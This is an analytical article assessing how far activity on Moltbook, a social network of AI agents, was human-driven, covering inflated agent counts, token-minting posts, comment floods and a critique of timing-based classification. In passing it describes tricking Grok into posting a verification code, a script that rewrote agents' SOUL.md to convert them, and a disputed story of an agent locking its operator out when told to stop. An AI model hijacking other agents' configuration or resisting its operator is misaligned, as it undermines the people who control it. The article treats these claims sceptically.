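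In his first post, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepted this, provided rk was telling the truth. By the end of the weekend he openly doubted it. His argument was based on a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models then available, this was about four hours. Most of Moltbook's religions and political movements fitted that limit, since an agent would announce one and then forget it. But Crustafarianism and a rival faith called Emergence were still running after three days, with dozens or even hundreds of followers, so he suspected intervention, "maybe divine, more likely human".

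The argument gives more reason to doubt that an agent sustained the religion than that an agent founded it. A person could write five tenets and put up a simple website in four hours, so an agent might have managed it overnight. The four-hour figure comes from programming tasks, and Alexander acknowledged that people dispute how far it applies to other work. He also allowed that the religion may have survived because the agent had standing instructions to keep working on it.

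The way agents joined explains some of the growth. According to a reader who inspected the church's site in its first days, an agent became a prophet by running a script that rewrote its configuration and its SOUL.md. The new text began "You are an awakened agent" and included the tenets. A convert would then read the creed at the start of every session, so its later devotion might not reflect its operator's wishes or persuasion by other agents. The script let whoever wrote it, whether rk or Memeothy, configure other people's agents.

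The account rk gave may be true, but it is the only direct evidence of what happened that night, and he had an obvious reason to prefer the more remarkable version.

### Attention and money

Several other famous accounts have clearer human fingerprints, usually because someone stood to gain from them.

A "Grok" account, named after the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, published a tender post about its love for Musk. Grok had no software that would let it post on Moltbook, yet the account was verified through the real Grok's account on X. According to Alexander, a person eventually admitted to arranging it with "an exploit". O'Reilly described what appears to be the same trick to Field. He got Grok to post the code phrase that Moltbook uses to confirm ownership, which gave him control of a verified account called Grok-1. This is the best-documented case of impersonation among the well-known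 accounts. It also shows that Moltbook's ownership check could verify someone who didn't own the X account.

A post by Shellraiser, an agent that declared itself king, received 316,416 upvotes, far more than any earlier post. Alexander didn't believe the site had that many agents and concluded that Shellraiser's operator had found a way to fake votes. A memecoin, a cryptocurrency traded mainly on the popularity of a joke or a name, soon appeared under Shellraiser's name with a stated market value of $4.35 million. Alexander assumed this figure was fake in some way. Holders of such a coin profit when more people hear the name, and he was sure that a person had run the whole campaign. Traders also made a coin in honour of Eudaemon, so even people with no connection to an agent could profit from its fame.

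An agent called SamAltman became notorious for spamming hundreds of posts. Its operator, known as Waldemar, said he had told it to "save the environment" and it had begun nagging other agents to use fewer words to save water. He said that when he tried to stop it, it locked him out of his accounts, and a friend had to unplug the small computer it ran on. The spam was real, but Alexander dismissed the rest as performance art, partly because no other agent of this type had shown anything like that ability. Others thought a joke might have got out of hand. The evidence for the lockout is Waldemar's posts and a screenshot of the agent announcing it, and an operator could have produced both.

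Promotion doesn't always require a person to direct each post. One agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it. A person had chosen the product, but the agents may have done the rest themselves. Alexander was willing to believe that at least one agent had done the job and collected the money without human help.

The screenshots could also earn money by themselves, even if no agent had written the post or the post had never existed, because X shares advertising revenue with some of its users. Field reported that Karpathy, backing away from his first reaction, complained of "explicitly prompted and fake posts/comments designed to convert attention into ad revenue sharing".

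Alexander searched X for people discussing their Moltbook prompts and found three, plus an agent that had posted about its own prompt. Most of the prompts were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". Four examples are far too few to generalise from, and people who had dictated a whole post would be less likely to say so. But telling an agent to go viral and letting the model choose the subject would be enough to produce much of what alarmed people.

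### Documented, probable and unknown

Most of these cases mix well-established facts with claims that no outsider has been able to check, so the table sorts individual claims rather than whole posts. "Documented" means that public records or a person's own demonstration support the claim. "Probable" means that the evidence favours the claim but doesn't settle it.

| Status | Claim |
|---|---|
| Documented | O'Reilly tricked the real Grok into verifying a Moltbook account that he controlled |
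| Documented | Eudaemon promoted a messaging app built by its own operator |
| Documented | @KookCapitalLLC published screenshots of an order to post a plan against humanity |
| Probable | CalCo's work, instructions or both shaped the post that Karpathy shared |
| Probable | Someone forged the third screenshot that Stewart examined |
| Probable | A person organised Shellraiser's votes and the promotion of its coin |
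| Probable | Waldemar staged or embellished the story of the SamAltman agent's revolt |
| Probable | Human guidance or a standing instruction kept Crustafarianism going |
| Unknown | Who composed the words of the post that Karpathy shared |
| Unknown | Who wrote the "Total Purge" manifesto, and on what instructions |
| Unknown | Whether rk's agent founded its religion without being asked |

Girnus's claim doesn't belong in any of these rows, because nothing supports it except his own post.

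These cases are also a poor sample of Moltbook. People on X shared them because they were startling, and someone with an app, a coin or an audience has more reason to arrange a startling post than an ordinary one. Human involvement is therefore likely to be more common among the famous posts than among the thousands that nobody shared. Li judged the viral narratives "overwhelmingly human-driven" from the timing of posts, but even if that is right, the human-driven share of the rest of the site could be much lower.

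## What the agent and activity figures measured

Estimating the human share of Moltbook would require a reliable count of its agents, but the count Moltbook advertised was badly inflated. On 1 February, within a week of the launch, the site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* described them as 1.5 million users arguing and founding religions, though it added that security researchers disputed the number. About 99% of these accounts had never posted.

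### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

The figure of about 17,000 owners came from a table of X handles and email addresses that Wiz found in the exposed database. Dividing the 1.5 million agents among them gives about 88 per owner. Wiz wrote that the supposed AI network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Fortune (2026) suggested that this finding alone could "puncture the mythos" that admirers had built around the site.

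But 88 is an average, and a few people with many accounts can raise it a lot. Accounts were free, and Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register them, so a short program could create them in a loop. According to eWeek, Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts using a single agent. By 6 February, Huamani was reporting that Nagli had directed his agent to register a million.

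Nagli is the only source for both numbers, but they are believable because there was no limit. Moltbook displayed a little over 1.6 million agents that week. If that total included all of his million, one researcher accounted for more than 60% of it, and the other 600,000 accounts average about 35 per owner. Many of those 600,000 may have had no owner, since claiming was optional.

The ratio of agents to owners is very different when only agents that posted are counted. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' posts with their owners' posts on X. For this comparison, it collected every agent that had posted by 2 February. Of these 20,894 agents, 17,745 had a linked X account. The number with linked accounts is very close to the number of owners Wiz had found two days earlier, so the typical owner probably had about one agent that posted.

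The "fleets of bots" were therefore mostly silent. Wiz's report also gives a more modest reading, that the ratio shows how easily anyone can inflate the figures of a platform that neither limits registration nor checks identity. The evidence supports that reading much better.

### Registered, verified and posting agents

Much of the confusion came from treating the counts of registered, verified and posting agents as one. A registered agent is an account that a person or program has created. A verified agent is one that somebody has claimed through X. A posting agent has published at least one post, though some researchers also include accounts that have only commented.

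Even without access to the database, a reader could have seen that most registered agents were inactive. Platformer reported that after five days the site had 1.5 million agents and a little over 124,000 posts. Even if every post came from a different agent, only about 8% of agents could have posted. By Luo and colleagues' count, the actual share on 2 February was about 1.3%.

Bulk registration by scripts fits the number of inactive accounts better than the explanation Luo and colleagues give. They say that Moltbook creates an agent automatically when an owner signs up, and that many owners never activated theirs. This can't be the main reason, because it would produce roughly one idle account per owner instead of dozens.

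Later counts come from researchers who ran crawlers, programs that repeatedly copy a site's public data. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) covered the first 61 days, and Garcia's team has the most recent figures. The June figures are the totals Moltbook displayed on its home page.

| Date in 2026 | Registered | Verified | Posted or commented | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | about 1.6 million | 17,745 (posting agents only) | 20,894 (posts only) | Luo and colleagues |
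| Launch to 29 March | – | – | 175,036 | Ayan |
| 6 June | 2,895,874 | 206,839 | – | Moltbook's home page |
| Launch to 6 October | – | – | 184,909 | Garcia |

Registrations nearly doubled between February and June, but the number of agents that had ever posted or commented grew by only about 10,000 between the end of March and October. That increase is approximate because the two crawls didn't capture exactly the same material. It amounts to around 50 new participants a day, which matches the "few tens per day" that Garcia's team observed at the end of their study period.

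Garcia's team estimated that about 12% of registered accounts were active by dividing their October count of active agents by the 1.5 million registrations of early February. Dividing by the June registrations instead gives about 6%.

A verified agent wasn't necessarily active either. In June Moltbook reported about 22,000 more verified agents than Garcia's team had seen post or comment by October. Their crawler missed some material, including roughly 15% of new posts from June onwards, but many people still seem to have claimed agents that never posted or commented.

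These totals are also cumulative, so an agent that posted once in February and never returned still counts in October. Ayan found that 28.7% of posting agents had posted exactly once, and that the median was three posts. Weekly figures give a better idea of the site's size. Garcia's team counted nearly 124,000 active agents in the busiest week, but the number then fell by more than 90%. On that evidence, fewer than about 12,000 agents took part in a given week in late 2026, when the site could advertise almost three million.

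### Posts that created tokens

The number of posts was misleading for a different reason. Ayan collected 2.19 million posts and found that 72% had no comments and that post lengths fell into two distinct groups, one of very short posts and one of ordinary prose. The short posts turned out to be instructions for creating cryptocurrency tokens, not messages to anyone.

Most followed a set of rules called MBC-20, which outside developers had adapted from a similar scheme on Bitcoin. One account first publishes a post that "deploys" a token by giving it a short name and a maximum supply. Other accounts then "mint" the token, claiming some of that supply, by posting a line of code with its name and the amount they want. A separate website reads these posts and credits the tokens to the accounts that posted them. If an agent's account is linked to a cryptocurrency wallet, the tokens can then move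 onto a public blockchain. Moltbook itself serves only as a public record of who claimed what.

By Ayan's count, 1,378,864 posts, or 62.8% of the total, were transactions of this kind. The figure includes some commands for launching tokens through other services and some posts registering wallets. On 9 February, the busiest day for posting, these transactions made up 356,484 of 371,221 posts, or 96%, and 73,750 agents posted for the first time. Almost all of the growth was accounts claiming tokens, though the totals alone would have suggested a fast-growing society of agents.

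The accounts that minted were mostly separate from those that posted ordinary text. Nearly 110,000 agents posted only transactions, about 56,000 posted only ordinary text, and 6,362 did both. Any discussion of what agents chose to say to one another must therefore exclude almost two-thirds of the agents that posted.

Minting is also very weak evidence of autonomy, because a plain script can publish a line of code as easily as an agent can. Ayan acknowledges that the data can't show how autonomous any particular account was. But people who wanted more tokens had a clear incentive to run many accounts, because Moltbook nominally allowed each agent one post every thirty minutes and adding agents let them collect tokens faster.

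The remaining 815,779 posts were natural language. Ayan sorted them by topic: 29% were about AI tools and coordination between agents, 11% about cryptocurrency, and 9% about Moltbook itself. Consciousness and identity, the subjects that had made the site famous, accounted for 7% of these posts and under 3% of all posts. Natural-language posting also held up better over time than transactions did, and by March agents were publishing about as many of each per day.

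Two earlier collections of posts must have missed most of the token minting, because each is smaller than Ayan's figure for 9 February alone. Li describes a complete collection of 226,938 posts up to 10 February, and *When Agents Talk* used 228,684 posts up to 13 February. Li's data includes 55,932 authors, while the other collection has only about 39,500 despite covering three more days. Percentages from these studies describe the collected posts, which may differ a good deal from everything on the site.

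### The comment floods

Comments were even more concentrated than posts. While cleaning their data, Garcia's team noticed posts with suspiciously round numbers of comments, such as 505, 1,005 or 2,005. Many of these comments were repetitive text from a handful of automated accounts. The team then searched for posts where most of the comments were duplicates or came from very few accounts. They found 33,578 such posts, 0.8% of the total, which held about 10 million comments, roughly half of all the comments the team had stored.

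Li found that four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, had published 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in Li's main collection, or 32.4%. Of their comments with a readable timestamp, 99.8% dated from 5 February. EnronEnjoyer alone wrote 46,074 comments, or about one every two seconds if spread over a full day.

Li argues that one person controlled all four accounts. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. The accounts also chose similar posts, at least 97% of which had fewer than ten upvotes. They commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other commenters. A script that goes through new posts and comments on each one from every account in turn would be expected to produce this pattern.

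The gaps alone don't prove it, because four unrelated scripts that all watched the list of newest posts would also tend to arrive close together. It is harder to explain why unrelated scripts would all become active on the same day and then all stop. The four accounts' combined share of the comments Li collected fell to 0.5% in the following days.

The wording of the comments suggests otherwise. Li used software to represent each comment's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were, with higher scores for closer meanings. For these four accounts, comments by the same account had an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for commenters in general. A person pasting the same few lines everywhere would have produced a much higher score. Li therefore allows that there may have been several operators, or one who deliberately varied the text.

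This is weaker evidence for several operators than it looks, because a single script can ask a language model for a new reply to every post, and the replies will vary as much as the posts do. Li also compared comments across the four accounts and got a score of 0.160, almost the same as the score within each account. If four people had each written or configured their own commenter, comments from the same account might be more alike than comments from different accounts. The lack of such a difference fits a shared source quite well, although short replies to unrelated posts may not have enough style to distinguish one source from several. A single controller is still the most likely explanation.

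The 32% figure is less reliable. Li describes it as a share of all platform activity but had collected only a fraction of the comments. Li's paper gives a total of 3.86 million comments for the two weeks, and the 131,399 collected from the four accounts are about 3% of that. Ayan found 4.4 million comments on 5 February alone. The four accounts may have written many more comments that Li didn't collect, so their real share could be higher than 3%, but nobody has shown that they produced a third of the discussion.

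Large comment counts on individual posts need the same caution. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a dataset of connections between agents, lists a warning by eudaemon_0 about malicious skills as its most discussed post. Moltbook's counter showed 126,454 comments on the post, while the dataset held 2,489 direct comments from 895 accounts. Another agent received 1,183 comments on three posts, with an average of fewer than two commenters per post. Somebody's software was posting comments almost continuously, which a visitor who looked only at the counter would have mistaken for popularity.

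### 2,328 agents under the founder's handle

*MoltGraph* also groups agents by the X account linked to them. One handle, mattprd, which belongs to Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had 2,328 agents, and no other handle had more than four. At first sight, this seems a much more damaging finding.

Mukherjee and colleagues say this is unsurprising because Schlicht created many agents to maintain and test the site. That probably explains some of them, such as ClawdClawderberg, which shares its name with the agent that helped him build Moltbook. But the researchers' tables also list many of the site's best-known agents under mattprd, including Pith, which wrote about switching language models, and Ronin, which advised agents to work while their humans slept. They also list eudaemon_0, which is CalCo's agent and so would not normally be among a founder's test accounts.

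An error in the ownership records is more likely. Moltbook may have filled in Schlicht's handle where an agent's real owner was missing, perhaps after the February reset forced operators to reconnect, or the crawler may have attached the wrong handle. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, but either would account for thousands of agents with such varied names being listed under one handle. The table is not evidence that Schlicht wrote the famous posts.

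The mistake affects the study's other results. *MoltGraph* was mainly an attempt to measure coordination, which the researchers defined as at least five agents commenting or voting on the same item within ten minutes. Coordinated posts received about six times as much early engagement as similar uncoordinated ones. Some of that difference is built into the definition, because a post must attract a lot of engagement quickly to qualify. To check that Schlicht's supposed maintenance accounts weren't responsible, the researchers repeated the comparison without accounts linked to the system. This removed more than half of the coordinated posts and reduced the ratio to under five. If the ownership records were wrong, the check also excluded popular agents that had nothing to do with maintenance.

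Without mattprd and its agents, the dataset has 9,546 agents and 9,018 X accounts, or about 1.06 agents per account. One person can own several X accounts, so some fleets could be split across them. Still, the ratio is consistent with the 2 February figures, and both suggest that most people whose agents took part in Moltbook brought just one.

### From counting accounts to identifying authors

The inflated figures show that Moltbook had far fewer participants than it advertised, and that a small number of operators could produce an enormous share of its visible activity. The owner count doesn't show that humans wrote the posts, though many readers concluded that they had. About 1.58 million of the accounts registered by 2 February had never posted, so they had no text whose authorship could be disputed.

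A high number of agents per owner would, if anything, suggest that the posts were not handwritten. Someone with 88 active agents would have little time to write for each of them and good reason to automate. Nagli, for example, had an agent register his million accounts. The automation might be a plain script instead of a language model, but in either case nobody would be typing as each account acted.

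Defenders of Moltbook's autonomy can read too much into the volume of activity. Garcia's team concede that they can't verify how independently the agents act, but argue that the volume makes it implausible that people were controlling individual interactions over a long period. Like Alexander's argument from the speed of the comments, their argument rules out only that people typed the posts by hand, and much of the volume came from minting and spam.

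With transactions excluded, Ayan's figures show that about 62,800 agents published the 815,779 natural-language posts, an average of only 13 each over two months. Activity varied widely, with some agents posting constantly and many posting only once. But a person could have written all of an average agent's posts by hand by typing one about every five days.

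## Can posting times separate people from agents

The times of an account's posts may help show who was behind it, which post counts can't settle. Ning Li, of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, used posting times in *The Moltbook Illusion* to sort accounts into autonomous and human-influenced, and other researchers have since used the method. In the version of 12 February 2026, Li classified 15.3% of the agents with enough posts to analyze as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Both figures depend on the assumption that autonomous agents post at even intervals and that human involvement makes the intervals less regular. But many other things can make an agent's posting irregular, and some people post at very regular times.

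### The heartbeat as a clock

An agent that followed Moltbook's original four-hour routine and posted on every visit would post about every four hours, day and night. An operator who wants a particular post will usually ask for it as soon as they think of it. If TidepoolClerk normally posts at midnight, 4 a.m. and 8 a.m., and its operator orders the laptop post at 9:10 a.m., that post comes 70 minutes after the previous one instead of the usual four hours.

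Li measured how even the gaps were with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{mean of the gaps}}$$

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps between posts typically lie from their mean. Dividing it by the mean gives the CoV, which lets us compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily. Perfectly even gaps give a CoV of 0. Posts made at random moments, at a constant average rate, give a CoV of about 1. Higher values mean that posts come in bursts with long silences between them.

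Li analyzed posts but not comments, because agents often comment in reaction to what others have just written. Li also discarded gaps of less than one second between posts as duplicate submissions. Of the 55,932 authors, 9,838 had the minimum of five posts needed for inclusion.

| CoV | Li's category | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
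| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li classifies authors below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. The median was 1.08, just above the cutoff for human influence.

The other 82% of authors had posted fewer than five times and were not classified. The autonomous group made up 2.7% of all authors, and the human-influenced group 9.6%. Li acknowledges that the unclassified authors may differ systematically from the rest, so the headline percentages can't be read as estimates for Moltbook as a whole.

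The result also changed a lot within a week. In the 7 February version, Li tested 7,807 authors with at least three posts each and classified 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. Li attributes the change to excluding comments and observing for longer, since an agent that looks regular for a few days may not stay regular for two weeks. That is plausible, but it means the split between people and agents depends heavily on how long a researcher observes them.

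### Tracing six themes to their first authors

Li then looked for the origins of the themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each theme, Li searched the posts and comments for a list of keywords, found the earliest match and looked up its author's timing category. Li also compared how common the theme was before the February shutdown and after the restart. Li classed a theme as "likely human-seeded" if its first author had a CoV above 1.0 or if its share of content fell by more than half after the restart.

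| Theme | Earliest match (UTC) | First author's timing | Decline after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 10.2% to 4.0% | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 0.51% to 0.18% | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Mixed (0.88) | 0.43% to 0.06% | Human-seeded |
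| "My human" | – | Unclassified | 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | – | Unclassified | 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

Li writes that no viral theme came from a clearly autonomous agent and that four of the six traced to accounts with irregular timing. By Li's figures, only three themes traced to such accounts. The first author of the anti-human theme fell in the mixed category, but Li moved that theme to the human-seeded group because of its steep decline.

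The absence of autonomous accounts among the first authors could also easily be due to chance. Only four of the six who first posted the famous themes had a timing category, and only 15.3% of all classified authors counted as autonomous. In a random sample of four classified authors, the chance of finding no autonomous ones is about 51%, and the chance of finding at least three irregular ones is about 39%. The first authors were therefore not noticeably different from other classified authors.

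The keyword search may not have found the right posts either. The consciousness keywords included "awareness" and "existence", and the hostility keywords included "obsolete" and "humans are", which would match "humans are asleep". The earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered it too sophisticated for "an untrained system", but the models behind OpenClaw agents are extensively trained and write this sort of essay easily. There is also no evidence that later posts about consciousness derived from this one, and thousands of agents had a default persona that raised the subject at the start of every session.

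For Crustafarianism, the earliest match was an announcement that "63 Prophet seats remain". Li thought the absurd tone and exact numbers pointed to a human writer. This is a judgement about style, and a language model asked for a lobster religion could produce both. The 20:40 UTC timestamp doesn't help check rk's story that his agent founded the religion while he slept, because that is afternoon in New York and the early hours of the morning in Singapore.

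Li also argues that themes declined because operators had to reconnect their agents after the shutdown and stopped promoting those themes. But the "my human" theme fell almost fourfold, more than consciousness, cryptocurrency or Crustafarianism. Li attributes that fall to the shutdown disrupting Moltbook's own suggestions, not to operators, but offers no direct evidence for this. If a theme can lose three-quarters of its share without operators having promoted it, a smaller loss in another theme isn't good evidence that operators were behind that one.

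A change in who was posting would explain the declines more simply. About two-thirds of the authors in the data (37,130) first posted after Li's initial period of observation. Casual social posts fell by 60% as a share of content, while technical posts rose by a third. Themes from the first week would have shrunk as a share of the total even if every agent that posted about them had continued as before. The cryptocurrency result is especially hard to fit into Li's account, because Li argues that promoters were the quickest to reconnect after the restart, yet treats the decline in cryptocurrency posts as a sign that human promoters were absent.

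### Posts that matched Moltbook's suggestions

Li had more direct evidence about platform scaffolding because SKILL.md was public. The version Li used suggested that agents post about something they had helped their human with that day, ask for advice on a tricky problem, or discuss life as an agent. Li searched for phrases matching these suggestions and found 5,585 posts, or 2.46% of the total. Of these, 3,110 were about life as an AI, 1,720 asked for advice, and 755 described helping a human.

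These posts averaged 38 upvotes, compared with fewer than 8 for other posts, and 23 comments, compared with 17. They also scored 4.71 out of 5 for "naturalness", compared with 3.53. It isn't clear how Li obtained the naturalness scores. According to the methods section, a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, rated every post, but according to the limitations section, such ratings cover 0% of the extended data.

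The 2.46% figure comes from counting phrases, which probably misses most of the file's influence. TidepoolClerk's laptop post is about life as an agent, but it would count as unprompted because it contains none of Li's phrases, such as "agent life" or "being an AI". The search would also pick up a post dictated by an operator if it included the words "need advice".

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects by comparing 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files with 1.3 million posts made up to 9 March. Every example of a posting command in those copies used the submolt called "general", and 63.4% of all posts went there. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the routine that agents follow on each visit and told them not to post "just because it's been a while". Posts per day then fell by 48%. The study had only four days of data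 after the change, but the fall is consistent with thousands of agents following the new instruction.

### What perfectly regular agents would score

The most serious problem with the CoV is that a single long interruption can outweigh days of regular posting. Suppose an agent has ten gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one of 44 hours while Moltbook is offline. The average gap is (10 × 4 + 44) / 11, or 7.6 hours, and the standard deviation is 11.5 hours. The CoV is therefore about 1.5, so Li's method would classify the agent as human-influenced even though no person intervened.

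Even if this agent had posted on schedule for the rest of Li's fourteen days, leaving about 73 four-hour gaps, its CoV would still be 1.02. Unless Li removed the outage from the gaps, every agent on a strict four-hour timer that posted both before and after the outage would end up in the human-influenced group. Li's description of the method mentions removing only gaps under one second.

The outage affects only agents that posted both before and after it, and many did not. But agents can look irregular for other reasons, including Moltbook's own instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's observation period, Moltbook changed the recommended interval between visits from four hours to thirty minutes. An agent that joined after the restart and followed both instructions exactly might have ten four-hour gaps followed by five days of half-hour gaps, which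 would give it a CoV of about 1.07.

An agent also doesn't have to post every time it visits. Suppose it has an independent one-in-four chance of posting at each heartbeat. The CoV is then the square root of one minus the probability of posting, or about 0.87, so Li's method would classify this agent as mixed. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats, so the autonomous category mostly excludes agents that post selectively.

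| Posting pattern | Who or what sets the times | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every four hours without a break | Timer | 0 | Very regular |
| Every four hours, ten normal gaps and one outage | Timer | 1.5 | Irregular |
| One four-hour heartbeat in four, at random | Timer and model | 0.87 | Mixed |
| Every four hours, then every half hour from 5 February | Timer | 1.07 | Irregular |
| Every half hour, with eight hours off each night | Timer | 1.86 | Irregular |
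| Once each evening at about nine | Person | Below 0.1 | Very regular |

The night-time pause in the table is an ordinary OpenClaw setting that an operator might use to save on model fees. It would push a very regular agent close to Li's most irregular category.

The person who posts at nine each evening would pass as an autonomous agent. Even if the outage made them miss two evenings, their CoV over the two weeks would rise only to about 0.5, because the resulting three-day gap is only three times their usual gap. The same outage would raise the CoV of a machine that posts often by far more.

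Li argues that a regular rhythm is hard to fake because posting every four hours, dozens of times, takes sustained effort. That is true for someone typing by hand, but most operating systems have a built-in timer that anyone can use to schedule prepared text. Li later concedes that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts.

The agents that posted regularly also don't seem to have followed the four-hour cycle. Li reports that the autonomous group posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or roughly once every two hours. Some other schedule, perhaps a custom heartbeat or a plain script, must have produced much of that regularity. Li's data can't distinguish between the two.

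### The shutdown as a test

Li had no set of posts known to come from prompted or unprompted agents, so Li used the shutdown to validate the method. Among operators who had to reconnect their agents, Li expected those actively using them to notice the reopening first, so human-influenced agents should return before autonomous ones. Of the classified authors who posted in the first six hours after the reopening, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

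The outage may have produced this apparently strong support. Any agent that posted before the closure and returned in those six hours has the outage among its gaps, and the four-hour example shows that this gap alone can make an otherwise regular agent count as irregular. Many authors in the overall figure had no such gap because they stopped posting before the closure or joined after it. The groups should therefore differ even if operators and timers returned at the same rate.

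The overall figure is also out of date. It comes from the 7 February version, where human-influenced authors made up about 37% of the total. In the later version they make up 54.8%, but Li kept the old comparison and statistical test. With the current figure, the difference would shrink from 51 percentage points to 33, and the 87.7% might also change if recalculated.

Li's account of who needed to reconnect is inconsistent. In most of the paper, Li says autonomous agents returned late because their operators had to notice the outage and log in again. But Li also found that 47.9% of active authors were autonomous in the days after the restart, up from 9.2% before the shutdown, and said this was because heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and came back before the human operators. The first explanation is correct, because Moltbook had cancelled every agent's key and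 all agents needed help to reconnect.

A smaller problem is that Li is inconsistent about when the closure began. Li's method puts it at 17:35 UTC on 31 January, nearly 68 hours before the restart, but the 44-hour figure fits 17:35 on 1 February. Li ended the "before" period at the earlier time, so the comparisons of themes may leave out a full day of posts from before the closure.

Other data make it unclear whether the closure was complete. Luo and colleagues collected posts dated up to 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. If the site had accepted no posts from the evening of 1 February, there would be none from 2 February. The timestamps might be wrong, or some agents might have been able to post during part of the outage.

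Of the 629 authors who looked autonomous in the initial period, 474 never posted again. This fits Li's idea quite well, since agents that nobody was watching would be expected to disappear when their keys stopped working. But Li gives no comparable figure for irregular authors, and agents of every kind left Moltbook quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent by early March.

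Li's paper also includes a note that the work took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI coding tools and may contain errors. That accounts for some of the inconsistencies. The outage gap is a more basic problem, because correcting the text wouldn't remove it from the calculation.

### When content and timing disagreed

In the 7 February version of the paper, Li reported a second kind of evidence that could have made up for the weakness of the shutdown test. The share of agents whose owners had no followers on X rose from 18.3% among very regular posters to 28.5% among very irregular ones. Promotional language, signs of a completed task and exaggerated talk about being an AI also became more common as posting became less regular. Li presented these trends as confirmation that the CoV detects human influence.

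The agreement disappeared with the larger dataset. Neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles was significantly associated with timing. Both associations measured 0.04 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Li now argues that the lack of association is informative, because timing and content must reflect separate aspects of human involvement.

That may be right. An operator could have an agent post advertisements on a fixed schedule, or prompt it at odd hours to write about philosophy. But no result could have counted against the method if agreement with the markers supports it and disagreement shows that it measures something separate. Li does acknowledge that the markers can no longer confirm the classification.

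Another finding reversed between the versions. In the earlier version, threads started by autonomous authors attracted slightly more comments than those started by human-influenced authors, averaging 24.8 compared with 21.8. In the later version, threads started by human-influenced authors attracted far more, 24.3 compared with 14.7. Li suggests that people write posts designed to get a response, which plausibly explains the later result but doesn't fit the earlier one.

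Li also tried to measure how quickly human influence fades as agents reply to one another, using the average number of words at each level of 267 threads that had replies to replies. Threads from human-influenced authors went from 119 words in the opening post to 65 in direct replies and 16 in the next level. Threads from autonomous authors went from 67 to 68 to 38. Li fitted curves to these averages and reported a "half-life" of 0.58 levels for human-seeded threads and 0.72 for autonomous ones. But the averages only measure length, and a short reply can follow a person's idea just as closely as a long one. The type of curve Li used also can't match the averages for autonomous threads, which rose slightly before they fell, because it can't change direction.

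### Irregular machines

Li's method works only if irregular posting is a sign of people, and the busiest accounts on Moltbook are a counterexample. Zerhoudi and colleagues took the 100 most active agents that were still active at the end of their study and calculated the CoV of the gaps between their actions. Ninety-nine were above the researchers' cutoff of 0.7 for irregularity, most of them far above it. The median gap was under four minutes for these agents and under a minute for many. One had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

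The researchers pooled 545,833 gaps between posts and found that 26% were shorter than one second, too short for a person to have been typing. Long idle periods separated these bursts. They attribute the pattern to programs that send requests in batches and pause between them. This kind of automation itself produces a high coefficient of variation (CoV).

The comparison with Li isn't exact. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments along with posts, while Li left comments out to avoid reactive bursts. Li also discarded gaps under one second, and the busiest 100 agents are unusual. The finding therefore shows that a high CoV alone isn't evidence of human involvement, but it doesn't show that 99% of Li's irregular authors were machines.

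Li's classification put two groups of posts at opposite ends of the scale, although software apparently produced both and people presumably chose the text in both. One group contained 118 identical posts with the slogan "AI Agents United - No more humans", all from authors whose posting times were very irregular. The Hackerclaw account published the same slogan thousands of times in a minute, which only software could have done. The other group consisted of posts about "CLAW Mint", 64% of which came from authors Li classified as autonomous. These were probably token claims of the kind that a simple script can publish.

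Researchers also can't see the schedule an agent is supposed to follow. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of how long Moltbook conversations last, treats each account's heartbeat as a hidden quantity because the data contain only the times of posts and comments. A six-hour gap could mean that the agent skipped a visit, visited without posting or commenting, or was set to visit every six hours.

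### Luo and colleagues' two tests for puppets

Luo and colleagues found that agents' posts resemble what their owners write on X. The resemblance would be trivial if the owners had written both, so the researchers looked for agents that might be human-run "puppets" and checked whether the result held without them.

The first test looks for signs of human daily life. An agent failed if it met at least three of four conditions:

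- It made fewer than 10% of its posts between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern Time.
- It was inactive for more than 12 hours in a row.
- Its number of posts per hour varied more than that of 90% of the sample.
- It made more than 90% of its posts at the weekend.

The first test flagged 942 of 10,659 agents, or 8.8%. The second, Li's cutoff of a CoV above 1.0, flagged 2,142, or 20.1%. The resemblance between agents and owners held up in both cases, which is useful for that study but doesn't show that either test flagged the right accounts.

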